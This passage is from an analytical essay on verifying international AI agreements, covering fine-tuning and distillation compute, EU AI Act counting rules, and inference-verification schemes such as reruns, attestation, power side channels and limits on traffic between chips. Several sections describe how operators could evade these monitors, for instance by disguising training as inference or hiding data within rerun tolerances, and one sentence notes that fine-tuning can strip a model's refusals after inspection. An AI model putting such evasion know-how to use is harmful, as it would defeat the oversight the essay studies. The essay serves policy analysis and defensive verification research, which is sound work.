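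In distillation, a finished model (the teacher) answers many requests, and a developer fine-tunes another model (the student) on the answers. The developer needs the teacher's text but not its weights, and many companies sell such text. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the programming-tool company Cursor, gives a price of $2.50 per million output tokens, so a billion tokens would cost $2,500. Sellers often forbid customers to train competing models this way and can look for suspicious accounts. But a service that sends out a million tokens a second produces a billion in 17 minutes, so a customer who buys a billion may not stand out.

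DeepSeek used a stronger variant, on-policy distillation, for its V4 models. The student model writes the answers, and the teacher model supplies the probabilities it would assign to each possible next token. A company usually has to run the teacher itself to get those probabilities, so the method is better suited to merging its own models than to imitating a rival's.

### What further training costs

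The rule of six operations per weight per token also applies to fine-tuning. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes

6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 206 hours for the fine-tuning. The 40% is a little generous, since Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning, which would raise the time to about 240 to 550 hours. The fine-tuning takes about 340,000 times less compute than a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek pretrained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the fine-tuning adds about 0.003%.

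Memory is a tighter limit than speed. Adjusting every weight in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 26 terabytes for V4-Pro. That would fill the memory of 320 H100s, although they would finish in less than an hour. Methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones take little more memory than running the model. At 8 bits per weight, about three servers with eight H100s each could fine-tune V4-Pro this way.

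RL takes more compute per token because the model must generate its attempts before training on them. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts two operations per weight per token for generation and six for training, eight in all. The table applies these rules to V4-Pro and a billion tokens. For RL, it uses Epoch AI's assumption that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak.

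| Method | Access needed | Computation | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 206 hours at 40% of peak |
| RL | Weights, and tasks a computer can mark | 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 550 to 2,200 hours |
| Distillation from bought text | Student's weights and teacher's text | 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 206 hours at 40% of peak |

Smaller models need even less compute. In the same paper, researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights, making three passes over 46,000 examples, then ran 50 rounds of RL, each with 128 problems and eight attempts per problem. This took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which on Epoch AI's assumptions is between a day and a half and five days on one H100.

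No plausible threshold on the size of a run would cover jobs like these. The question is how much they can add.

### The evidence from 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for such gains. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio C′/C, where C is the number of operations used to train the model and C′ is an estimate of how many it would have taken to reach the improved model's score without the post-training improvement. A gain of 5 means the improvement raised the score on that test as much as five times the training computation would have.

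They calculated this ratio for a range of published techniques. Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the ratio was at least 20, while the fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computation used in Toolformer's original training. The ratio was above 5 for most of the techniques, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation of the original run. A few techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, needed no training and only increased the computation needed to run the model.

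If a fivefold gain carried over to the largest models, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could match an unimproved one trained with 10²⁶. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of ability considered hazardous. Negotiators could likewise set the computation threshold five or twenty times lower.

It's hard to say how big the buffer should be, though. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 on tests of following instructions, above 130 on some other language tests, and none on many others. These ratios depend so much on the test that no fixed margin would cover every case. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own, and they have little confidence in any single figure. The tests measured ordinary skills, so a gain of 20 on general knowledge is weak evidence of how much more a model could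 help someone make a pathogen.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's protections, so a model that refused dangerous requests in front of inspectors may answer them later.

### The growing share of reinforcement learning

In 2023 developers put so few resources into post-training that a verifier could reasonably have treated the first run as all of the training, but this is no longer true of every model.

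| Model | Date | Post-training compared with pretraining | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | Cost |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100% | Computation |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | About 570% | Computation |

The first row comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which lists 5,000 chip-hours for post-training out of 2.788 million in total. The third is a claim in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor says 85% of the computation went into additional training and RL on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original run, the later training used 5.7 times as much computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* reports xAI's similar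 claim that it ran RL for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips.

The companies reported all of these figures themselves, in different units. The figures don't show that every developer has moved so far, and Cursor's models specialise in programming. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the costs of a fully open model, still attributes most of the chip-hours to pretraining. The model's post-training took about nine days, partly because the developers repeated each stage to find good settings. One search ran four versions at once on 256 chips each for 36 hours, or about 37,000 chip-hours.

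A training stage that uses more of the computation does not necessarily contribute more of the model's ability. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that divided a fixed computing budget between pretraining and RL in different ways. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. RL consistently improved the chance of solving a problem on a single attempt. In the larger models, it barely changed the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pretraining could raise it. RL seems mostly to have made these models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

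That would help anyone who wants to check the first run, but only partly, because reliability can itself be dangerous. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. The models in this experiment were also tiny by commercial standards, and it is disputed whether the pattern holds for large ones. Epoch AI says in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that RL can enable a model to do tasks it could not do before with any amount of run-time computation.

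The share of RL may not keep rising. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers could increase RL so quickly only because they started from a very low base. He estimates from OpenAI's results that they typically need 10,000 times more RL to match the gain from 100 times more computation at run time, and he expects such increases to become impractical soon. Epoch AI replies that the data are thin and that RL has probably become more efficient since the models he studied. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total computation, which it would have little reason to pay for if it believed later training could do everything.

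### What distillation transfers

RL on this scale occupies enough chips for an inspector to notice. But distillation lets a developer do the RL once and then transfer much of the result to other models with little compute.

DeepSeek did this in-house. For V3.2, it trained a specialist model in each of six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, using a large amount of RL for each. DeepSeek then used the specialists to generate training data for a single general model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, models trained on this data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further RL effectively closed the gap.

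The result shows that training on outputs can transfer most of what RL has added, at least when conditions are good. They were very good here because the teacher and student started from the same base model and DeepSeek controlled both. A company that buys text from a rival has a different base model and sees only the final answers, and its student may imitate the teacher's style better than its skill. DeepSeek's report does not show how well distillation works for an outsider.

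An older estimate, by Davidson and colleagues, does involve a weaker student. They estimated that fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations improves it about as much as 10 times the training compute would, for about 2.5% of the small model's training cost. On the tests they used, a student trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would roughly match an ordinary model trained with 10²⁶.

Distillation also makes compute figures harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 acquired some of its reasoning ability from DeepSeek-R1 during post-training, which took only 5,000 chip-hours. That total excludes the chip-hours spent training R1, so the 0.2% in the table understates how much V3 gained from training beyond its own pretraining.

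### The comparison with low-enriched uranium

Reactor fuel poses much the same problem for nuclear inspectors. Enriching uranium to 4% takes two thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, yet states can legally hold tonnes of it. Inspectors can accept this because they can weigh and seal the uranium. Training a base model is also most of the work of producing a fine-tuned one, but nobody can seal every copy of the base model.

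Further enrichment also uses up the material. A state needs about 24 kg of 4% uranium for each kilogram at 90%, so a missing stock can yield only a limited number of bombs. Fine-tuning leaves the original model intact, so one file can be the starting point for any number of dangerous versions. The enricher also still has a third of the work to do, on centrifuges that inspectors may find, while the fine-tuner in the V4-Pro example has only 0.003% of the work left.

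AI inspectors have one advantage over nuclear inspectors. Any low-enriched uranium can become weapons-grade if the centrifuges run for long enough, but a small amount of fine-tuning may never make a weak model dangerous. RL works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, and a few thousand examples cannot teach it broad scientific knowledge. Base models below some level of ability may therefore be safe to publish. That level probably differs from one danger to another, and better fine-tuning methods would lower it.

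### Counting later training towards the total

Supporters of checking training have three main replies. They would count later training toward the original total, inspect large RL runs as well, and prevent others from getting strong base models. The table shows what each measure would cover.

| Case | Add to the total | Inspect large RL runs | Restrict access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs large-scale RL on its own model | Covered | Covered | Missed |
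| Another company does so on a published model | Covered if the first run counts | Covered | Future models only |
| Someone fine-tunes a published model on a few servers | Covered on paper, hard to detect | Missed | Future models only |
| Someone distils a model from bought text | Student's training only | Missed | Missed |
| A thief fine-tunes stolen weights | Covered on paper, hard to detect | Covered only if large | Theft is harder |

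The European Union already has rules for counting training compute. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider must then test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts toward that total. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act.

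If a provider trains its own model further, even after release, that computation counts towards the model's total. V4-Pro's pretraining comes to about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the 10²⁵ threshold, and post-training that used another 10% would bring the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵, just over it. The guidelines accept estimates within 30%, so an honest developer might report either figure. Providers must also count the computation used to generate private training data, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts.

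However, the rules leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. A company could spend 10²⁶ FLOP training a teacher and distil it into a student, and the student's total would include the compute used to generate the teacher's answers but none of the 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the compute for the answers isn't counted if they are publicly available, because developers may be unable to distinguish them from other text on the internet. Excluding this compute is sensible for paperwork, but it leaves a large gap in an agreement meant to limit what models can do.

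The European Commission applies a different test to those who modify someone else's model. As a rough guide, it treats them as the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If they don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Composer 2.5 would be an exception if Cursor's 85% figure means what it seems to, because its later training would then have used about 17 times the limit.

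The test misses nearly everything else. For V4-Pro the limit is about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 10,000 times the fine-tuning job in the example. The test also misses some combinations of training that would be caught if a single developer did all of it. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an outsider adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.15 × 10²⁵ is over the systemic-risk line, but the outsider doesn't count as a provider because it added only 28% of the original compute. On a plain reading, a chain of companies could each add 30% without any of them crossing the limit. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, if it learns of the model.

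The Commission meant its one-third test to decide which companies must give documents to whom, and it expected few modifiers to reach that limit in 2025. An arms-control agreement could drop the test and add every operation to the original total, so that any fine-tuning of a model already at the threshold would need permission. Inspectors could not enforce that rule. With one snapshot per chip every ten days, as in Shavit's example, a job of 206 chip-hours produces fewer than one snapshot on average and has about a 42% chance of producing none, so even an inspector who examined every chip in the world would often miss it.

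### Inspecting large reinforcement-learning runs

Large RL runs are much easier to find. Because RL uses chips inefficiently, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 10% of peak speed would occupy about 39,000 H100s for a month, four times as many as a pretraining run of the same size at 40%. An agreement whose threshold applied to all runs, not only pretraining, would cover the heaviest later training in the table of shares if those runs were above the threshold. It would also cover an outsider who started from a published model, and no one would have to reconstruct how that model was made.

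Much of RL is harder to verify because it looks like inference. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) separates the computation into writing attempts, scoring them and updating the weights, and recommends that researchers report the split as well as the total. The split also matters to inspectors. Writing is a quarter of the work under the eight-operation rule, but it takes 20 of every 26 operations if a developer writes ten attempts for each one it learns from. An inspector who recorded only changes to the weights would then miss more than three quarters of the run.

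Cursor has gone further and uses its customers' sessions for RL. It uses their reactions as the reward and releases an improved version of its Composer model several times a day. The same computation then serves a customer and contributes to training, so an inspector should count it as both inference and training. It's also unclear which version the inspector should test, since one that passes in the morning may be replaced by evening.

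### Restricting access to strong base models

If small training jobs use too little compute to detect, governments can try to keep the weights of strong models from people who might misuse them, for instance by banning their publication. Outsiders could still pay a developer to fine-tune a model for them, but the developer would keep the weights, see the training data and could refuse the job. Of the three replies, this is the only one that does much to stop a terrorist group with a few servers.

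A ban would come too late for V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, and for any ability that someone can bring out of them with a few hundred chip-hours. It would also have a downside, since companies like Cursor build useful products on other people's base models.

A ban also wouldn't restrain developers, who can fine-tune their own models for any purpose on chips that inspectors would expect to be busy. A company that sells its model's answers is also selling material for distillation. To prevent that, it would have to limit what customers can buy as well as what they can download, for instance by answering questions on dangerous subjects only for vetted users. OpenAI limits the most powerful cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra in roughly this way, but this is company policy, and no foreign inspector checks it.

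## Can inference be verified?

A developer could train a model openly, pass every inspection of the training run, and then use the model for something the agreement forbids. Inspectors would not find out, because their work ends when training ends. Training used to determine most of what a model could do, and running the model took little compute. This limit on inspection matters more now that developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer.

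### More computation per answer

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and up to a point, writing more improves its answers. Users can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. Both methods improve results by using more computation for inference, which researchers call inference scaling. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) treats OpenAI's first reasoning models, from 2024, as the turning point. Extra inference did little for earlier models, but reinforcement learning made later ones better at using it. A smaller model given enough inference can now match a larger one on some tasks.

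The effect of parallel attempts is easy to calculate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 459. But someone has to recognise the successful attempt. A hacker can test an attack on a copy of the target's software within minutes, while testing a pathogen design requires a laboratory. Repeated attempts therefore probably help hackers more than they help people making biological weapons.

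Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that the consequences of extra inference depend on where developers spend it. If they spend it mainly on serving users, he expects it to "derail" the approach of governing AI through thresholds on training computation, since a model below the threshold could perform like one above it. But he also expects open-weight models and the security of secret weights to matter less. A thief who needs enormous computing power to get good answers doesn't gain much from the weights alone. The first models to match humans would also have less impact, because few people could afford to run them.

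If developers instead use the extra inference inside training, Ord finds the effects harder to predict. It might revive the growth of pretraining, and it might allow a loop in which developers run a model for a long time to reach answers, train a successor to reach the same answers quickly, and then run the successor for a long time.

By 2026 developers were doing both. The RL runs described earlier consist largely of a model generating attempts, which is inference, and Cursor trains on its customers' sessions. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that inference scaling sometimes costs as much as a small training run. According to its review, writers on governance increasingly regard training thresholds as a useful but insufficient first filter.

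It is still disputed whether inference scaling makes stolen or published weights less dangerous. Ord's argument implies that it does. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests the opposite, because if extra inference narrows the gap between open-weight models and the best secret ones, criminals have less need for the secret ones. Both effects are plausible, and which one is larger depends on how much computing a particular harm requires.

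### How many copies a cluster can run

DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token, so writing a token takes about 2 × 49 billion operations. An H100 can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips that serve users spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At 10% utilisation, 100 chips produce

100 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 / (2 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 102,000 tokens a second

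That is enough for about 2,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. "Copy" here means a separate session, since one set of weights in memory can serve many sessions at once.

| H100s | Tokens a second | Copies at 50 tokens a second | Time to write a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16,300 | 330 | 1.9 years |
| 100 | 102,000 | 2,000 | 113 days |
| 100,000 | 102 million | 2 million | 2.7 hours |

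The first row shows the largest group of chips that the November 2025 draft agreement would leave unmonitored. V4-Pro fits in their memory at 4 bits per weight, with some room for working data. All the figures are rough. A model that used ten times as many weights per token would need ten times as many chips, and a better-run service might get several times more output from each chip.

Some harms don't need large-scale inference. A group that wants advice on making a weapon needs only one copy of a model. A gang attacking a single company could make the 459 attempts above in two rounds on 16 chips. Even mass persuasion doesn't need a huge data centre. Sending ten million people a personal message of 1,000 tokens every day takes about 116,000 tokens a second, which 113 chips could generate.

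Replacing workers would take many more chips, since ten million copies working at the same time would occupy about 490,000 H100s. AI research is in between, since 100,000 copies would need about 4,900 chips, plus whatever their experiments used. Monitoring large clusters could therefore help limit mass unemployment or a sudden acceleration of AI research. It would do little to stop a terrorist with a few servers, unless the task needed so much inference that a few servers were too slow. Sixteen chips can write a billion tokens in 17 hours, so Ord's reassuring point about stolen weights would apply only to very large tasks.

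### Every copy has to be monitored

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains why rules on deployment are demanding to verify. If an agreement requires developers to show that a model is safe before they use it, and to keep using it as they described, verifiers have to know about all inference with that model, because even one unmonitored copy can be used to break the rule.

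Random chip inspections work for large training runs because a run spreads its evidence over thousands of chips, but inference can fit on a single server. Suppose a violator runs a forbidden model on eight of a million declared chips. To have a 90% chance of including at least one of the eight, inspectors would have to examine a quarter of all declared chips, since the chance of missing all eight would then be 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.1. For the largest training run in Shavit's example, they would need only 12 chips.

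Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitoring that data centre closely, which they call "one promising approach". If the weights never leave, the model can run only on the chips inside, so verification would mean supervising a few known buildings instead of attempting an impossible search for copies. Weights are so easy to copy and load elsewhere that there may be no other way to enforce a rule covering every copy of a model. But this approach requires a cooperative owner as well as good security, and it cannot contain a model whose weights have already been published.

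Verifying inference may also conflict with how companies want to build data centres. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a study of data centres and power grids, predicts that inference will overtake training in energy use. According to the study, companies may move inference into thousands of small sites near cities if users want fast responses, or keep it beside the big training clusters if access to large collections of data matters more. A mixture is considered most likely, with urgent requests handled near users and heavy work in regional centres. Each additional site that holds the weights would have to be guarded and inspected.

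### Telling training from inference

Some agreements would need only a coarse check. If states paused training but allowed inference, inspectors would only need to tell which of the two a cluster was running, and its power use offers a clue. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a training run keeps thousands of chips close to full power for days or months. At intervals many of them go idle together, and the site's power draw can fall to 20–25% of its maximum within seconds before recovering. Power use for inference varies with user activity, so it rises when people start work.

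In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested the idea on a single Nvidia H200. They put a current sensor on its power supply and made 930 five-second recordings at ten million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not encountered before. Training was recognizable mainly from the moment when the chip updates the weights, a step that inference doesn't have.

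In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 3% error rate would mean 3,000 mislabeled chips in a single reading. Repeated readings would help only if the errors were random, and a program that looks like training once will probably look like training again. The 97% accuracy was also measured on operators who were not hiding anything. Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 further recordings using four disguises meant to make training look like inference. An agreement between rivals would depend on accuracy against such disguises.

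A verifier might prefer a single meter outside the building, which reveals less about individual jobs. The signal is then harder to read. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the total as

power of the site = main training run + smaller training runs + fine-tuning jobs

and compares this with the same site when inference replaces the main run. Training repeats the same steps over and over, which gives its power use a regular rhythm. But the smaller runs have rhythms in the same range, so the verifier has to pick out one beat from several.

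Chips also report their own activity to software. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these reports to look for training, including training that operators try to disguise. As the title indicates, the method adds no load to the chips. However, the reports pass through the operator's own machines, so the verifier needs a way to check that nobody has altered them.

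All these methods depend on training and inference looking different, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the difference may fade. It is already small for RL, because most of an RL run is inference and a sensor could correctly label it that way.

Even correctly labelling a computation as training or inference would leave out much of what negotiators might care about. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that neither distinguishing training from inference nor measuring total FLOP is enough. He considers rules under which developers could deploy only approved models, and nobody could use those models for certain purposes, such as fraud. The hardest violation to catch would be the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. To detect that, verifiers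 need to know the model's inputs and outputs.

### Recomputing sampled outputs

The most direct way to check a declared piece of inference is to repeat it. The operator states the model, the input and the output. The verifier then runs the same weights on that input and compares its output with the declared one. A match shows that the declared model produced that output from that input.

Unfortunately, the same model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which the same software ran one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, although it was set to always choose the most likely next token. The cause is rounding. With numbers rounded to three digits, 100 + 0.4 is 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and a different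 order can change the result slightly, which occasionally changes a token and then everything after it.

One solution is to accept small differences between the operator's results and the verifier's rerun. *DiFR* compares the operator's tokens with the verifier's own calculation and needs no other information from the operator. In other methods, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reviews, the operator records a few of the model's internal values as a fingerprint, and the verifier checks that a rerun produces similar values. These methods can reveal that a provider has swapped the model or changed its settings. But an operator can use the tolerance to hide a little data in ordinary-looking text or a little extra work on the chip.

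In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tried to remove the tolerance. He found that widely used inference software gives results identical to the last bit when the verifier uses the same chip type, software versions, weight format, division of the model among chips, and batch size (the number of requests a chip handles together). Two chips of the same type from different suppliers gave identical results. Some programs for compressed models were exceptions, because their order of addition depended on which part of the chip finished first. At least one of the affected models gave stable results with a different program.

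Of these conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a service runs; nearly all the others stay fixed. The operator therefore has to record one extra whole number at each step, which adds almost no overhead. An earlier approach forced the software to give the same result at every batch size, which reduced output by about 20%. DeepSeek claims to have made that loss negligible for V4.

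Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so a verifier wouldn't need to own the same chips. He tested it mostly on separate pieces of a model with 4 billion weights, and checked one complete pass through all 36 layers. That model is far smaller than one with a trillion weights spread over many servers. But if exact matching works at the larger size, an operator can't blame a mismatch on rounding and has to explain it some other way.

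Verifiers would not have to repeat much of the work. In the example above, 100,000 chips produce 102 million tokens a second. If the average answer has 1,000 tokens, that makes about 8.8 billion answers a day. Suppose one answer in a million is false, or about 8,800 a day. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, the verifier needs

ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2.3 million answers

Repeating those would take about 0.026% of the day's computation, the work of 26 chips, but a single false answer would go undetected on 99.97% of days. Sampling is suited to detecting harms that need many copies. It is nearly useless against one dangerous conversation unless the violator returns repeatedly.

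Mathematical proofs could in theory replace the rerun. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can show that the calculation was correct without revealing the input or the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* puts the proving time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. At 100 seconds per token, proving a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours.

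### Making the record complete

Reruns can check only what the operator has recorded, so the record has to be complete. Cankaya's system overview relies on network taps, the cable devices that Baker and colleagues also proposed. The taps give the verifier only hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the full text. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching records into an isolated room of computers. The computers rerun the work and release only an answer in an agreed form, such as "approved model, permitted use".

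Unlike Shavit, who needed a cluster that both sides trusted, Cankaya assumes that neither government will trust a chip made by the other. Each side would provide its own simple devices, both sets would do the same calculation, and a mismatch in the results would reveal tampering. He wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Part of that looks achievable. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, another of Cankaya's notes, estimates that taps on a data centre's external connections would cost under 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Traffic between chips inside the building is far heavier, and taps on it would probably have to be introduced gradually.

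Verification depends on physical security. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device at the cluster's boundary that removes unused space in data packets and evens out their timing, so that nobody can use either to send a hidden message. The device works only if all data leaving the building passes through it, so somebody has to guard against other cables and transmitters. Cankaya proposes that guards or cameras watch the equipment continuously.

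Cankaya also raises a political difficulty. A hash might fail to match because of cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if cheats can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, the agreement won't deter them. He wants both sides to agree in advance on steps for investigating mismatches, after trials have established how often innocent ones occur.

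### Attestation from protected hardware

A verifier could have the chip report which program it is running, rather than repeat the work. Some processors can create a protected area in memory that the machine's owner cannot read or change. When software loads there, the hardware takes a measurement of it, similar to a file hash, and signs the measurement with a secret key that can be traced to the manufacturer. This process, called attestation, lets a remote verifier check the signature and compare the measurement with that of an approved program.

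Companies already sell this technology to customers who want to keep their data secret from a data centre's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protected area covers several chips and the connections between them. The keys become available only after the verifier checks the signed reports from both the main processor and the AI chips.

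Baker and colleagues propose adapting attestation to arms control by having system software issue a certificate for each job. The operator would declare whether the job was training or inference and where the weights and data would be stored in memory. The software could check the declaration and, for instance, confirm the result of a safety test. The verifier would also need to know that no certificates were missing.

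Attestation could leave a smaller margin for error than power meters, since the chip has direct access to what it runs, but it works only if the hardware is trustworthy. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about AI models, assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware is trustworthy and explicitly excludes physical attacks on it. That is reasonable when a company rents chips from a cloud provider, but not when the suspect is a government with unlimited access to its own chips. A Chinese verifier also has little reason to accept an American manufacturer's signature. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips were secure enough against a well-funded state, and Baker and colleagues note that owners might have to replace insecure chips, which would cost far more than adding a meter.

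Attestation can also be combined with reruns. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lets a customer rerun recorded blocks of fine-tuning or inference in a protected area, allowing for rounding differences. The customer can check more blocks by renting more protected machines, so the cost rises in step with the amount checked.

### Fingerprints of memory

Verifiers could also check inference by using the snapshots in Shavit's scheme to see what is in a chip's memory. If a snapshot's hash matches that of an approved model, that model was in memory at the time. If two hashes taken a day apart are the same, nobody has trained those weights in between. But some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small extra set, so the verifier also has to account for the rest of the memory.

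Scher and Thiergart describe a version that doesn't rely on the chip's own software. A separate secure processor would sit beside each AI chip, take snapshots of its memory and compare them with the declared job. An enclosure around both could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In November 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one such device in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the approach as in an early design stage.

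### Limits on traffic between chips

An agreement could make some uses of chips impractical rather than trying to find out what the chips are doing. A training run spread over many chips has to exchange huge amounts of data between them at every step, while inference sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

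At the rates used above, a pod of 128 H100s running V4-Pro writes about 131,000 tokens a second. At 4 bytes each, they need 4.2 megabits per second, so a limit of 10 would leave enough room. To train the same model in the ordinary way, each pod must send an adjustment for every weight at each step. At two bytes per weight, that is

1.6 × 10¹² × 16 bits ≈ 2.6 × 10¹³ bits

which takes about a minute at 400 gigabits per second and 30 days at 10 megabits. A large training run has many thousands of steps.

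The verifier doesn't need to see any code, data or weights, which makes this the least intrusive of the methods. It also looks cheap, since Scher and Thiergart expect it to require only small changes to existing equipment and physical access for installation and monitoring. The main drawback for owners would be that they could no longer switch the same chips between training and inference.

A pod can still train by itself. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 128 H100s would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to reach the 10²⁴ that the draft agreement prohibits. The pod could also fine-tune an existing model in hours, or generate attempts for an RL run elsewhere. Sending a new version of V4-Pro into the pod would take about 15 days at 8 bits per weight, so those attempts would come from an outdated model. RL would still be possible, but less efficient.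 Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit on it.

### Declared machines only

The table applies the methods to five possible violations, on the generous assumption that each method works as its designers intend.

| Violation | Recomputed samples | Attestation | Memory fingerprints | Traffic limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run on declared chips | Only if verifiers also count chip-hours | Detected | Detected | Prevented |
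| Small fine-tuning job on declared chips | Only if verifiers also count chip-hours | Detected | Detected if a snapshot catches it | Missed |
| Unapproved model on declared chips | Detected if sampled | Detected | Detected if a snapshot catches it | Missed |
| Approved model used for a forbidden purpose | Detected if sampled and the text is examined | Missed | Mostly missed | Missed |
| Any of these on undeclared chips | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

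*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) estimated that the whole field had about 15 full-time engineers and had spent less than £15 million. Tom Milton, who wrote it, runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that is building a pilot for verifying inference. He was asking the British government to support the field, and says openly that his company would benefit. He also suggested that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, should try to disguise training and inference from the pilot's monitors. Negotiators would learn more from that test than from another accuracy figure obtained with cooperative operators.

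Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about verification than the state of the technology might suggest, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without that technology. If guards watch every door and cable, inspectors can tolerate a lot of hardware they don't fully trust. But neither guards nor sensors can monitor an undeclared building. A violator would have to hide 100,000 H100s to run 2 million copies of V4-Pro secretly, but only 16 to run 330 copies.

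## Can training be hidden, or shrink below the threshold?

Verifying training only works if forbidden runs are too big to hide. A violator could build a data centre that inspectors don't know about, or split the run among many small sites. Better algorithms could also shrink the run below the threshold, so that it wouldn't need to be hidden. Nuclear inspectors have faced the problem of secret sites for decades, and they handled it badly for a long time.

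### Undeclared nuclear sites

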